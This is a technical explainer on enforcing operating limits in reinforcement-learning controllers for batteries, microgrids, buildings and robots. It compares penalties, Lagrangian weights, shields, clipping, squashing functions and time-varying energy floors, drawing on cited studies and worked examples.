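Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, trained a simulated KUKA arm with seven joints to move as fast as possible. The arm had to keep each joint within limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The best strategy is to swing every joint back and forth between its position limits.

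Their own method calculates the range of safe accelerations for each joint and maps the policy's output linearly onto that range, as with the battery. The range includes only accelerations that leave a safe acceleration available at every later step.

They compared this with two penalties. The "hard" penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded its position or speed limit. The "soft" penalty gradually reduced the reward once a joint passed half of either limit. They trained a policy for each method at 240 and at 20 commands per second, then generated 1,000 five-second trajectories with each policy. In the table, 1.00 is the joint's limit.

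| Commands per second | Method | Trajectories with a violation | Average speed | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Built-in limits | 0.0% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240 | Soft penalty | 8.0% | 0.51 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240 | Hard penalty | 52.7% | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20 | Built-in limits | 0.0% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | Soft penalty | 1.2% | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
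| 20 | Hard penalty | 41.5% | 0.58 | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The policy with built-in limits was the fastest and never broke them. At 240 commands per second, it came close to the highest possible average speed of 0.92. The soft penalty reduced violations but almost halved the speed, because it discouraged the movements that the task rewarded. Under the hard penalty, a policy lost only the reward for the steps in violation, so it lost little by overshooting briefly, much as with the €10 penalty for the battery.

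This task is an unusually hard test for penalties because it rewards the robot for working at its limits. Kiemel and Kröger also tested only one version of each penalty and no Lagrangian method. A stronger hard penalty might have reduced the violations, but it would probably have slowed the robot further.

### A village microgrid

Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues (2026), in *Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids*, tested built-in limits on a system with many more rules. They simulated a village not connected to a main grid, using a year of measured demand and wind data. Demand ranges from 180 to 540 kW. A wind turbine supplies up to 400 kW, two fuel generators are rated at 400 kW each, and a battery stores 672 kWh and can charge or discharge at 600 kW.

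The battery's state of charge must stay between 10% and 90%, or above 5% in an emergency. A generator needs three minutes to warm up and five to cool down. Once on, it must run for at least 30 minutes and produce at least 120 kW, and its average power over 48 hours of operation may not exceed 70% of its rating. The generators must start and stop in a fixed order and share the load equally. Above all, supply must match demand at every minute.

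The researchers divided these rules among nested shields. Each device has its own shield, another coordinates the two generators, and a top-level one balances the whole microgrid. Each shield simulates the equipment below it to check how that equipment will respond. Each minute, the policy therefore chooses only the battery's power and whether to start a generator, stop one or do neither.

Warm-up and cool-down can leave a generator unavailable for up to eight minutes. To prevent a shortage in that time, the top-level shield simulates the next nine minutes before it accepts a start or stop command. In the simulation, demand rises and wind falls at the fastest rates on record while the battery discharges at full power. If this leads to a shortage, the shield substitutes the most similar command that avoids one. A second simulation holds wind and demand constant but forbids the use of emergency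 reserves.

The team trained the policy ten times from different random starting points and tested it on 100 days spread across ten months. The policy used 24% less fuel than a rule that utilities already use, with similar battery wear, and broke no limits. That rule always keeps one generator running and starts the second when the first has been close to full power for five minutes.

A policy that chose its commands at random also obeyed every limit, because the shields corrected those commands, but it performed badly. The fuel saving therefore came from what the trained policy had learned.

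The study also tested a policy trained and run with a penalty for power shortages instead of the nine-minute check. It burned more fuel, wore the battery slightly more, and still left the village short of power at times. The researchers think the large penalty made it too cautious. A Lagrangian policy, which was not part of the 2025 preprint, avoided shortages but burned more fuel than the shielded one.

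Penalising the policy whenever the shield intervened also made it worse. The policy kept the generators on for longer, which made interventions less likely but used more fuel. Other designs use related penalties, such as the penalty on the amount clipped in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids*.

The shields' guarantee holds only if the simulations match the real equipment and wind and demand never change faster than in the records. The results come from a simulator that gives the shields the exact state of every device.

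### Heating and cooling

The strongest evidence in favour of the Lagrangian method comes from a study of heating and cooling, *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, November 2026). The study used a competition in which one policy has to control buildings it has never seen. Every five minutes, the controller adjusts air flow and heating in each zone. The score is a loss, so lower is better, with weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.2 each for energy cost and carbon emissions.

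To exclude the effects of training, the researchers first compared fixed penalty weights with hard limits in a controller that solves an optimisation at each step. On the training buildings, a comfort weight of 10,000 matched the hard limit to within 0.2%. With a weight of 3,000 the score was 7.5% worse, and with 1,000 the controller almost stopped maintaining comfort. On 48 new buildings, the weight of 10,000 scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit, and 3,000 scored 379% worse. A hard limit needs no weight, whereas a fixed weight that suits one set of buildings can be too low for another because the shadow price of comfort varies with the building and the climate.

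They then trained policies in three ways. The first used the competition's score as its reward, in effect a fixed penalty for discomfort. The second used a Lagrangian weight. The third used projection. Before each command took effect, a program replaced it with the nearest one that would keep the zone comfortable, according to a model of the building. The table gives total loss, then comfort loss, in thousandths per step.

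| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 / 21.9 | 93.2 / 21.3 | 61.4 / 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 49.9 / 5.7 | 46.6 / 2.2 | 43.7 / 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 / 10.1 | 37.8 / 0.6 | 40.0 / 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 / 21.2 | 28.0 / 1.6 | 57.2 / 0.13 |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start, so the policy could focus on energy and carbon early on. The policy with the fixed penalty never learned to keep them comfortable, even though the weight on comfort was about four times its shadow price, which in theory was large enough. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues suspect the problem was that all the zones in a building shared one reward value, which made it hard to tell which zone's command had caused the discomfort.

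With longer training, the Lagrangian policy achieved the lowest total loss, while the projected one got worse at saving energy and carbon. The researchers do not know why, but the training algorithm may have credited the policy's original command for a result that the corrected command produced. The final comparison used only two training runs per method, tested on four buildings for a week each.

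The Lagrangian policy had a better total score than the projected policy, but about 12 times the loss of comfort. That may be acceptable for a comfort target. If the requirement were a ramp-rate limit in a connection agreement, the lower energy bill would not make up for violating it.

No learned policy performed nearly as well as the optimising controller, which has hard limits. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the optimising controller had a loss of 0.012, compared with 0.035 for the Lagrangian policy and 0.050 for the projected one.

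### Where penalties are the better tool

Penalties suit preferences that the owner is willing to trade off. Nekoei and colleagues put fuel use and battery wear in the reward, with a weight that a utility can change to favour one or the other. Omidi and colleagues use penalties only to choose among legal set-points. Their penalty for a new daily peak in battery power is linear, because a quadratic one would give the policy almost no signal for slightly exceeding the old peak.

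A hard limit can be the wrong choice when the limit expresses only a preference. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues recalculated their optimisation results with a much lower value on comfort. Once comfort was worth less than its shadow price, the controller with a penalty outperformed the one with a hard limit by up to 28%. Likewise, if a battery's owner may break a limit for a known fee, the penalty should equal that fee.

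Penalties are also useful when there is no model for determining which commands are permitted. Projection requires working backwards from the requirement to the commands that satisfy it, which can be too difficult when the outcome is distant or random. A penalty only requires detecting a violation after it happens. But the policy then learns by causing violations, so it should train in a simulator or where violations do little harm.

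If such a requirement is strict, Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting with the Lagrangian method. A weight that never stops growing is often a sign that no policy can meet the requirement. But if the tolerated average violation is zero, the weight can never fall, so the engineer has to look at the violations themselves.

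## What do squashing and clipping do to learning?

Decoding keeps the set-points within the limits whatever the network's weights are, but training still has to find weights that perform well. It does this by varying the output and comparing the rewards. Near a limit, squashing and clipping turn different outputs into the same or nearly the same set-point, so comparing their rewards gives little information about which output is better. Learning can slow down, or the policy can end up at the limits without a good reason.

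### Many outputs, one set-point

Suppose for simplicity that the raw output z is already in kilowatts and the decoding only clips it to the permitted interval from L to U. The slope of the set-point u is then:

du/dz = 1 if L < z < U, and 0 otherwise

Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the bell curve from which training draws z. Let R be the total reward that follows from a set-point and R′ its slope. The average reward J changes with the mean as follows, where E is the average over all draws:

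dJ/dμ = E[R′(u) · du/dz]

Draws outside the interval contribute nothing to learning. Suppose the interval is 200 to 600 kW, the best set-point is 500 kW, and the mean has drifted to 900 kW with a standard deviation of 100 kW. Only about one draw in 740 falls below 600 kW. All the others are clipped to 600 kW and earn the same reward, so the rewards give almost no indication that a lower output would be better. With the same standard deviation but a mean of 650 kW, 31% of draws fall inside the interval.

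A mean beyond the bound can be useful when the best set-point is the bound itself. If that bound is 600 kW, a mean of 900 kW produces 600 kW at nearly every step despite the noise. But if a lower set-point becomes better later in training, there is almost no gradient to bring the mean back.

Clipping also makes the gradient noisier. Many algorithms, including the widely used PPO, estimate it by multiplying each draw's reward, measured against an expected value, by (z − μ)/σ². With a mean of 650 kW, this factor is −0.004 for a draw of 610 and +0.02 for a draw of 850, although both deliver 600 kW. One remedy is the clipped-action policy gradient, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, list among earlier work on bounded commands. It gives every draw above U the same factor, the slope of the log-probability of exceeding U:

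φ(α) / (σ · [1 − Φ(α)]), with α = (U − μ)/σ

Here φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ is the probability of a value below α. In the example, both draws get a factor of 0.0051. This is the average of the factors it replaces, so the correction reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value. The correction can't recover missing information, and with a mean of 900 kW, still only one draw in 740 is informative.

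Rate clipping is especially prone to this problem. From a previous set-point of 400 kW, only raw outputs between about 0.20 and 0.69 give a set-point strictly inside the permitted interval of 200 to 600 kW. If training starts by drawing outputs from a standard bell curve around zero, 58% of them give exactly 200 kW, 24% give exactly 600 kW, and only 18% give a value in between. Linear mapping avoids this because it spreads all outputs across the interval.

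### The slope of tanh

Tanh never makes two different outputs exactly equal, but it brings them very close together near the bounds. Its slope is:

da/dz = 1 − tanh²(z)

For the example battery, raising the raw output by 0.1 raises the set-point by about 100 kW when the output is 0, 18 kW when it is 1.5, and 1 kW when it is 3. An algorithm that differentiates through the decoding multiplies its gradient by the slope of this curve, so the gradient is very small when the output is near 3. PPO doesn't differentiate through the decoding, but it also gets little learning signal there, because sampled outputs around 3 all give nearly the same set-point and reward.

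At an output of 3, the squashing function of Liao and colleagues still has a slope of 0.032, about three times that of tanh.

Tanh still seems to be at least as good as clipping. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 policies on five simulated movement tasks to compare design choices like this one. Tanh did slightly better than clipping overall and 30% better on one task. They suspect this is mostly because tanh makes the first commands smaller.

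The initial weights mattered more. Shrinking those in the network's last layer, which centres the first outputs on zero, improved performance on the humanoid task by 66%. Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend making them 100 times smaller. If the output is squashed, this also means training begins where the squashing function is steepest.

### The probability of a squashed command

Some algorithms also have to calculate how likely each command was. For a continuous quantity, this is a density, or probability per unit, and squashing changes it by pushing outputs closer together near the bounds.

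Take a narrow strip of raw outputs of width δ around z, where the bell curve has density q(z). The probability of landing in the strip is q(z) · δ. Tanh turns the strip into a narrower one around a = tanh(z), with width (1 − tanh²(z)) · δ. The probability of landing in it is unchanged, so the new density π(a) satisfies:

π(a) · (1 − tanh²(z)) · δ = q(z) · δ

Dividing and taking logarithms gives:

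log π(a) = log q(z) − log(1 − tanh²(z))

The last term is the Jacobian correction. Scaling a to kilowatts divides the density by another constant, which doesn't affect the gradient.

The correction can be large. On a standard bell curve, the density at 3 is one ninetieth of the density at 0. After squashing, the density at the matching command, 0.995, is 0.449, slightly higher than the 0.399 at a command of 0. Without the correction, a program would calculate far too low a density for commands near full power.

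Rounding can also cause trouble. In single-precision arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once z exceeds about 9, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An equivalent formula avoids this for positive z:

log(1 − tanh²(z)) = 2 · [log 2 − z − log(1 + e^(−2z))]

For negative z, the program can use −z instead, since the slope of tanh is the same on both sides.

PPO's main calculation doesn't need the Jacobian correction. It divides a command's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, and He and colleagues show that the Jacobian cancels in this ratio. This works only if the program keeps the raw sample. Stable Baselines3 keeps it and clips only the copy it sends to the simulator.

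### A distribution that already has bounds

The Beta distribution makes both clipping and tanh unnecessary, because it only produces values between 0 and 1. The network returns two positive numbers, α and β (unrelated to the α above), and training draws a share x with density:

f(x) = x^(α−1) · (1 − x)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The set-point is u = L + (U − L) · x. With α = 8 and β = 2, the average share is α/(α + β) = 0.8. In a permitted interval of 200 to 600 kW, the average set-point is 520 kW, with a standard deviation of 48 kW.

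Every draw is a legal set-point, and different draws always give different set-points. However, programmers often keep α and β above 1 so that the distribution has a single peak, and an average near either end of the interval then requires a very large parameter. For example, a policy that should often run the battery at full power has to learn to output an α above 99 to reach an average share of 99%.

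### How an exploration bonus can push commands to the limits

Many algorithms give the policy a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out its outputs are. The bonus keeps exploration from fading too early. With a bounded output, the bonus's effect depends on whether the program calculates entropy before or after squashing.

Before squashing, the entropy of the bell curve is:

H(z) = log σ + ½ log(2πe)

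The mean doesn't appear in this formula. The bonus therefore always favours more noise and does nothing to keep the mean away from the bounds. After squashing, the Jacobian adds a term:

H(a) = H(z) + E[log(1 − tanh²(z))]

The slope of the entropy bonus with respect to the mean is −2 · E[tanh(z)], which is negative for a positive mean and positive for a negative one, so the bonus now pulls the mean towards the centre. It also stops favouring ever more noise, because a very wide bell curve piles the squashed commands up at both ends of their range. With a mean of 0 and a σ of 1, the bonus already favours less noise.

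He and colleagues tested this on a simulated body that walks using 80 muscles. A policy trained with PPO set each muscle's activation between 0 and 1, 250 times a second, and earned reward for matching a recorded walk. With clipping and the usual entropy bonus, 89.07% of the commands were within 5% of a bound. When the same skeleton used 14 motors instead, the share was about 10%.

Exploration noise was not the only cause. He and colleagues recalculated the policy's commands without noise in the situations it had visited, and 83.83% were still near a bound. The network's mean was outside the permitted range 82.12% of the time. The muscles' slow response did not cause this either, since bypassing it in the simulation left the share of commands near a bound at 87.38%. A Beta policy reduced that share to 15.28% and received slightly more reward.

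They then replaced clipping with tanh and trained three policies for each treatment of entropy. The table's "noise removed" column uses the same visited situations, while the last column uses new walks with the noise switched off.

| Entropy bonus | Commands near a bound | With noise removed | Reward | Reward with noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the raw output | 71.42% | 60.72% | 13,829 | 899 |
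| None | 29.76% | 25.67% | 16,011 | 9,154 |
| On the squashed output | 18.83% | 11.62% | 15,539 | 5,001 |

Tanh alone made only a modest difference, and most of the improvement came from changing or removing the bonus. The policies without a bonus earned the most, even though more of their commands were near a bound than when the bonus was applied to the squashed output. The last column shows why the controller should also be tested without exploration noise, which engineers usually switch off once a controller is in use.

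In a second experiment, where a simulated dog has to stand, the shares were in the same order, at 45.57%, 23.64% and 5.26%. This time the bonus on the squashed output also earned the most reward. Simple penalties on the network's mean reduced the share to 2.49% or less, but earned lower reward. Several methods can therefore move commands away from the bounds, but none of those tested earned the most reward in both tasks.

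### What this would mean for equipment

For the example battery, "within 5% of a bound" means charging or discharging at 900 kW or more. If the battery did this 89% of the time, as the muscles did, it would spend over 21 hours a day near full power. Ignoring losses, it would go through at least 4.8 full cycles a day. If it did this 18.83% of the time, the time near full power would account for about one cycle a day.

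Extra cycles wear out the battery. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* includes wear in the running costs of a simulated 21 kWh household battery that costs €3,000 to replace. Among the simple rules it tests, leaving the battery unused cost the least.

Fast reversals are another concern. In the dog experiment with the bonus on the raw output, commands jumped from near one bound to near the other 4.7 times a second. With the noise off, the rate was still 2.3. Putting the bonus on the squashed output reduced these rates to 0.06 and 0.01. He and colleagues did not run tests on real hardware, so the effect of the reversals on wear is unknown.

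A ramp-rate limit would prevent such jumps in the battery's power, but a policy with extreme outputs would still change the power as fast as the limit allows. If its outputs kept switching sign, the power would rise or fall by 200 kW every five minutes.

Running at a limit can also be the right decision. If a battery only trades on price and its efficiency is constant, revenue rises linearly with power, so full power is often the most profitable choice. An engineer can check whether running at the limits is a training artefact by retraining with a different entropy treatment and seeing whether the commands stay at the limits and the profit is maintained.

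### What rate clipping adds

Reinforcement learning normally assumes the Markov property, which means that the current observation and output contain everything needed to predict what happens next, apart from chance. Rate clipping breaks this property if the observation doesn't include the previous set-point.

A raw output of 1.5 gives a set-point of −700 kW if the previous set-point was −900 kW, but 905 kW if it was 900 kW. Negative set-points discharge the battery and positive ones charge it. At a price of €0.20 per kWh, five minutes at −700 kW earns €11.67, while five minutes at 905 kW costs €15.08. Without the previous set-point as an input, the network can't distinguish the two cases. If they are equally common, it learns to predict the average cost of €1.71, which is wrong for both.

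The same applies to any other rule that depends on the past. In the generator-scheduling task in *SafeOR-Gym*, the observation includes each generator's present output because the ramp-rate limit depends on it. It also includes enough on/off history to check minimum running and resting times. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, 2026), the observation instead includes the time until each generator may next start or stop.

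Rate clipping also weakens exploration. Suppose the policy's target power is zero and the exploration noise has a standard deviation of 500 kW. Without a ramp-rate limit, about one draw in 18 takes the battery to 800 kW or more. With the limit, getting from idle to 800 kW takes at least four steps, and the targets in those steps must reach at least 200, 400, 600 and 800 kW in turn. If each draw is independent, the chance is:

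0.345 × 0.212 × 0.115 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00046

That is about once in 2,200 attempts. Usually, a low draw cancels a high one before the battery's charge has changed much. Training may therefore rarely include a long charge at high power, even though that could be the profitable choice when electricity is cheap for an hour or two.

Incremental decoding makes the battery's power drift instead. If the raw outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the change in power at each step has a standard deviation of about 83 kW. After an hour, the power is typically about 290 kW from its starting value, ignoring the power bounds.

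The remedy is to use noise that persists across steps. If the program holds one random draw for four steps, the chance of reaching 800 kW goes back up to one in 18. He et al. mention two established methods of this type, pink noise and state-dependent exploration, but their own experiments drew new noise at every step.

### Is the clip part of the policy or the environment?

A training algorithm can treat the clip as part of the simulator and learn what happens when the network returns a raw output. It can also treat the clip as the last layer of the policy, learn the value of the clipped command, and calculate gradients through the clip. Markgraf and colleagues compared these two approaches for projection in general, of which clipping is the one-dimensional case.

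The best achievable reward is provably the same for both placements of the clip. For some algorithms, even the training is identical. A2C, for example, draws random outputs and estimates the value of each situation, but not of individual commands. Moving the clip doesn't change its calculations, so the weights receive the same updates at every step.

Whether the clip belongs to the environment or to the policy matters for algorithms such as TD3, which train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each command. The policy then follows the critic's slope towards better commands. If the clip belongs to the environment, all raw outputs beyond the bound have the same result, so a perfect critic would be flat there. A real critic may still have some slope, which can help by chance. If the clip belongs to the policy, the clip's zero slope always removes the gradient beyond the bound.

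The experimental results were consistent with this. Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 seven times on each of four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's energy. Treating the projection as part of the policy was slightly better for the pendulum but clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs failed to converge.

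Adding a penalty for the distance between the original and the corrected command fixed the failures. With the better of two such penalties for each task, the policy version matched or beat the environment version with a similar penalty. But it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, mainly because it required differentiating through an optimisation. A clip for one battery would avoid most of that extra computation, since its slope is either 0 or 1, but a limit shared by many devices may need the full optimisation.

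For a single battery, it is simpler to start by treating the clip as part of the environment because the training algorithm needs no changes, though the real controller still needs the clip.

### Overriding a choice or removing it

On/off decisions raise the same issue. If the policy tries to switch off a generator that must keep running, the simulator can override the decision. The training algorithm then adjusts the probability of "off" based on what happened with the generator on. Masking removes the illegal option before the policy samples an action. If only "on" remains, its probability is 1 and the decision has no effect on training.

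Pramita and O'Sullivan compared the two on a model of the Irish power system. Every hour for three days, the policy decided which of 51 generators should run. They trained each version with PPO three times and tested it on 100 new three-day periods. With overriding, the simulator changed 70 to 110 decisions in each period, or about 2% to 3% of the total.

The schedules cost 51.2% more than the optimum with overriding and 40.9% more with masking. Part of that difference may come from how the researchers chose among saved versions of each policy. When they selected the masked policy using a different method of dividing demand among the generators, its excess cost rose to 46.2%. Masking therefore probably reduces the excess cost here by about five to ten percentage points.

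A much larger problem remained, because both versions kept about twice as many generators running as the optimal schedule's average of 12.9. A simple rule that switches on the cheapest generators until they cover demand plus a small margin cost only 1.6% to 7.1% more than the optimum, although it left some demand unmet.

Pramita and O'Sullivan trace much of the excess to exploration. During training, random draws sometimes switch off a generator the system needs, and unmet demand is very expensive. Keeping spare generators on protects against this noise but wastes fuel once the noise is off. To test this, they took a policy that ran few generators and added random switching during further training. The average number running rose from 15.0 to between 17.0 and 19.1. Starting from a policy that imitated optimal schedules and training it cautiously with little noise brought the cost to within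 2.6% of the optimum.

Linear mapping and the Beta distribution are the counterparts of masking for a power set-point. Both confine the choice to the permitted interval, so the simulator doesn't need to correct it.

### Should training penalise the amount clipped?

If the decoding does clip, a penalty on the clipped amount can restore the missing slope. With p as the power before clipping and u as the set-point, the reward becomes:

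r′ = r − λ · |p − u|

Beyond the bound, r stays constant but the penalty keeps growing, so there is again an incentive to return to the interval. The set-point stays within the limit for every value of λ, whereas the previous section relied on the penalties to enforce the limit.

The penalty does change which policy is best. Take the earlier example of a 900 kW discharge cap, with a price of €3 per kWh and exploration noise of 50 kW, where each extra kilowatt delivered earns €0.25 per step. The best average discharge before clipping is the one at which a further increase would gain as much in revenue as it costs in penalties:

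| Penalty per clipped kilowatt | Best average before clipping | Average delivered |
|---|---|---|
| €0.025 | 967 kW | 898 kW |
| €0.25 | 900 kW | 880 kW |
| €2.50 | 833 kW | 831 kW |

A small penalty does almost no harm here, but a large one keeps the battery well below a limit that the clip already enforces. With the noise off, the first two policies deliver exactly 900 kW and the last only 833 kW. The right penalty also depends on the price. At €0.10 per kWh, the penalty of €0.025 would lower the best average to 866 kW.

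The microgrid controller in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* combines a clip with this kind of penalty. The penalty applies only to power beyond what the battery can store or supply, because that system's energy limit is stricter than its power limit. The researchers tried eight weights from 0 to 2 and compared the resulting costs, excluding the penalty. A weight of 0.1 gave the best average across 28 test households, ahead of clipping alone. The other weights still did better than most of the simple rules, so the exact value was not critical.

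This policy uses the previous hour's demand and solar power to choose what share of the surplus or shortfall the battery should handle, because it doesn't yet know the current values. An unexpected change can therefore cause clipping, and a penalty, even after a sensible decision.

Markgraf and colleagues found that, with A2C, a penalty on the squared distance greatly improved results for the pendulum and quadrotor, slightly improved them for building energy, and slightly worsened them for steering around obstacles. In the balancing tasks, the best command usually lies well inside the safe range, so discouraging corrections also improves performance. But the shortest route around an obstacle runs close to the edge of what is allowed. When they trained the pendulum policy with TD3, too large a penalty considerably harmed it. In the village microgrid described earlier, penalising interventions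 increased fuel use.

In *SafeOR-Gym*'s generator-scheduling task, the simulator clips any change that exceeds the ramp-rate limit and records a penalty proportional to the excess, separate from the reward. Lagrangian methods can then try to keep the total penalty below a chosen threshold. In both this task and the battery task, at least one of the eight algorithms came within 35% of the best possible reward while staying under the threshold. All eight trained with the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether it helped.

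On this evidence, a small penalty is worth trying when the best set-points are usually inside the interval, with a run at λ = 0 for comparison. It is poorly suited to the ramp part of rate clipping. A battery at 400 kW with a target of 905 kW has 305 kW clipped in the next step, even if 905 kW is the right target. Penalising that amount would teach the policy to avoid distant targets and ramp more slowly than necessary. Penalising only the part of p outside the power or energy limits avoids this.

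## Can a required end state be guaranteed in the same way?

A controller can miss an end-state requirement even when every set-point it sends is permitted. Suppose the example battery must store 1,000 kWh, half its capacity, at midnight. At 18:00 it holds that much, and the evening price is high. The policy ramps up to full discharge, the look-ahead limit brings the power down in time, and the battery is empty by about 19:20. It then stays idle because no limit requires it to recharge. All 72 set-points from 18:00 to midnight lie within the permitted interval, but the battery ends the day 1,000 kWh short.

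A guarantee is still possible, but the decoding has to account for how much the battery can charge before the deadline.

### Budgets and targets

Requirements over a period are either budgets or targets, and only budgets are easy to enforce by clipping. A budget caps a total, such as the fuel a generator may burn or the energy a battery may deliver in a day under its warranty. A target requires a total to reach some value.

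A clip can enforce a budget as it runs out. If the example battery may deliver 2,000 kWh a day and has delivered 1,950, the remaining 50 kWh allow at most 600 kW for the next five minutes. The ramp-rate limit lowers this maximum to 400 kW, because ramping down to idle also draws on the budget. The look-ahead formula for stored energy gives the 400 kW figure if the remaining budget replaces the remaining energy.

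*Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration* (Zhang, Eseye and colleagues, 2022) uses such a clip. Its policy restores power to important customers during a six-hour outage, partly with a 400 kW turbine that has fuel for 1,200 kWh, enough for three hours at full power. Once the fuel is gone, the simulator sets the turbine's output to zero whatever the policy returns. The clip cannot make the policy save fuel for the last three hours, so it has to learn that from the reward.

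Budgets are easy to guarantee because a controller can always stay within one by doing nothing. A target is harder because the controller has to act to meet it, and by the last step it may be too late. The data-centre task of Pan and colleagues includes such a target because computing jobs have to be finished. The benchmark records unfinished work as a safety cost but does not prevent it.

### An energy floor that rises towards the deadline

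The decoding can guarantee a target by working backwards from it to set an energy floor that changes over time. At any moment, the battery must hold at least the target energy minus whatever it can still add before the deadline.

Without a ramp-rate limit, the example battery could draw 1,000 kWh from the grid at full power in the last hour before midnight and store 950 kWh of it at 95% efficiency, so 50 kWh at 23:00 would be enough. With the limit, an idle battery must charge at 200, 400, 600 and 800 kW before it reaches full power for the remaining eight steps. Over the hour it draws 833.3 kWh and stores 791.7 kWh, so the floor at 23:00 is 208.3 kWh.

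The floor depends on the previous set-point as well as the time. A battery discharging at full power must first ramp down, and it loses energy while it does. The table gives the energy in kilowatt-hours that the battery must hold to reach 1,000 kWh by midnight.

| Time | After discharging at 1,000 kW | After idling | After charging at 1,000 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | No floor | No floor | No floor |
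| 23:00 | 780 | 208 | 50 |
| 23:30 | 1,160 | 683 | 525 |
| 23:55 | 1,070 | 984 | 921 |

Two of the entries exceed the target because a battery that is still discharging heavily so late will lose more charge than it can regain before midnight. At 22:00 the target has no effect. For an idle battery, the target starts to matter only about 70 minutes before midnight.

A short function calculates the most energy the battery can add in n steps after a set-point u:

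```
def most_added(u, n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(n):
        u = min(p_max, u + r)            # climb as fast as allowed
        if u > 0:
            total += dt * 0.95 * u       # charging
        else:
            total += dt * u / 0.95       # discharging
    return total
```

Call its result G(u, n), and let g(u) be the change in stored energy from one step at u. If n steps remain, including the present one, a set-point u is acceptable when:

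E + g(u) + G(u, n − 1) ≥ E_target

The left side grows with u, since a higher set-point stores more now and starts the rest of the climb from a higher level. The condition is therefore a lower bound on the set-point. Call the smallest acceptable value B. The program can find it by repeatedly halving an interval, and the decoding adds it to the other lower limits:

L = max(p_min, u_prev − r, −D, B)

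Here −D is the look-ahead limit on discharging, as before. Suppose the battery is idle at 23:00 with 300 kWh stored. The ramp-rate limit alone permits −200 to 200 kW, but B is about −26 kW, so the battery may idle or discharge very slightly. If it idles, the next permitted interval is 168 to 200 kW, so it has to start charging.

The guarantee follows by induction. If the battery is at or above its floor, the steepest permitted climb reaches the target, so the first set-point of that climb is acceptable. By the definition of B, every acceptable set-point leaves the battery at or above the next floor. Like the argument for power and ramp-rate limits, this one holds whatever the network's weights are. It needs a correction for targets above about 92% of capacity, because a battery charging at full power needs spare capacity to ramp down after the deadline.

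If the battery must end within a band, such as 45% to 55%, the program also needs a ceiling, which it derives in the same way from the most energy the battery can still discharge. The battery can end anywhere between the lowest and highest energy it can reach. As long as that range overlaps the band, at least one set-point satisfies both bounds.

The floor guarantees the required energy at midnight, but not a good price. A policy that does not charge until the floor forces it to will buy at the last hour's price, whatever that is. Training with the floor in place can teach the policy to charge earlier when that is cheaper, if its observation includes the time left.

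### What can defeat the floor

The calculation assumes that the battery can charge at full power until a known deadline. Each part of that assumption can fail.

The grid connection may not have room for 1,000 kW. On the connection shared with a factory, described earlier, the battery can count on only 600 kW. The end state can still be guaranteed because this worst case is known, but the floor must be higher. A battery that is idle at 23:00 can store only 522.5 kWh in the last hour, so the floor at that time rises from 208 to 478 kWh.

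Outages are more damaging. Suppose the grid fails for 20 minutes in the middle of the last hour. The battery loses four charging steps, and its charging power then has to ramp up from zero again, so it stores only 316.7 kWh instead of 791.7, a 60% reduction from losing a third of the hour. To allow for one such outage, an engineer has to set the floor at 683 kWh. If outages can last any length of time, no floor below the target is safe.

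The deadline can also move, for example when the battery is in an electric bus that leaves early. A battery that is exactly at its floor at 23:00 and charges as fast as it can holds 525 kWh at 23:30, so it is 475 kWh short if someone unplugs it then. When the departure time is uncertain, the controller has to use the earliest plausible time as the deadline. If the bus may leave at any moment, the controller has to charge it immediately and keep it charged, so it cannot wait for cheaper electricity.

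### A reserve for power cuts

If a power cut could come at any time, the owner can require that the reserve always be sufficient. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, imposed this requirement on a simulated household with a solar panel and two batteries. At every minute, the household had to be able to run for an hour without the grid.

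They calculated the necessary charge by backward reachability, which generalises the energy floor. The calculation starts at the end of the imagined hour, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable. It then steps back one minute and finds every charge from which some permitted battery power meets the household's needs and leads to an acceptable charge. After 60 of these one-minute steps, it gives the set of charges that are safe now.

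This set changes with the forecast. If demand will exceed solar power by 2 kW for the whole hour, the batteries need about 2 kWh above their minimum. On a sunny day, the set can also have an upper limit, because the model has no way to reduce the solar panel's output and the batteries would have to absorb the surplus.

A program then replaced each command from the policy with the nearest one that balanced supply and demand and kept the batteries in the safe set. The researchers compared this with a policy with the same built-in power and storage limits but only a penalty for an insufficient reserve. A third version used the first policy without its reserve check.

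| Controller, over 50 simulated days | Largest shortfall in the reserve | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and run with the reserve check | 0.00000006 kWh | 100% |
| Trained with the check, run without it | 0.40 kWh | 99% |
| Trained with a penalty instead | 0.67 kWh | 93% |

The tiny shortfall in the first row comes from the solver's numerical tolerance. The reserve cost about 7% more than the penalty, mostly because it held energy that the household could otherwise have used. Each check took at most 0.23 seconds, well within the one-minute step.

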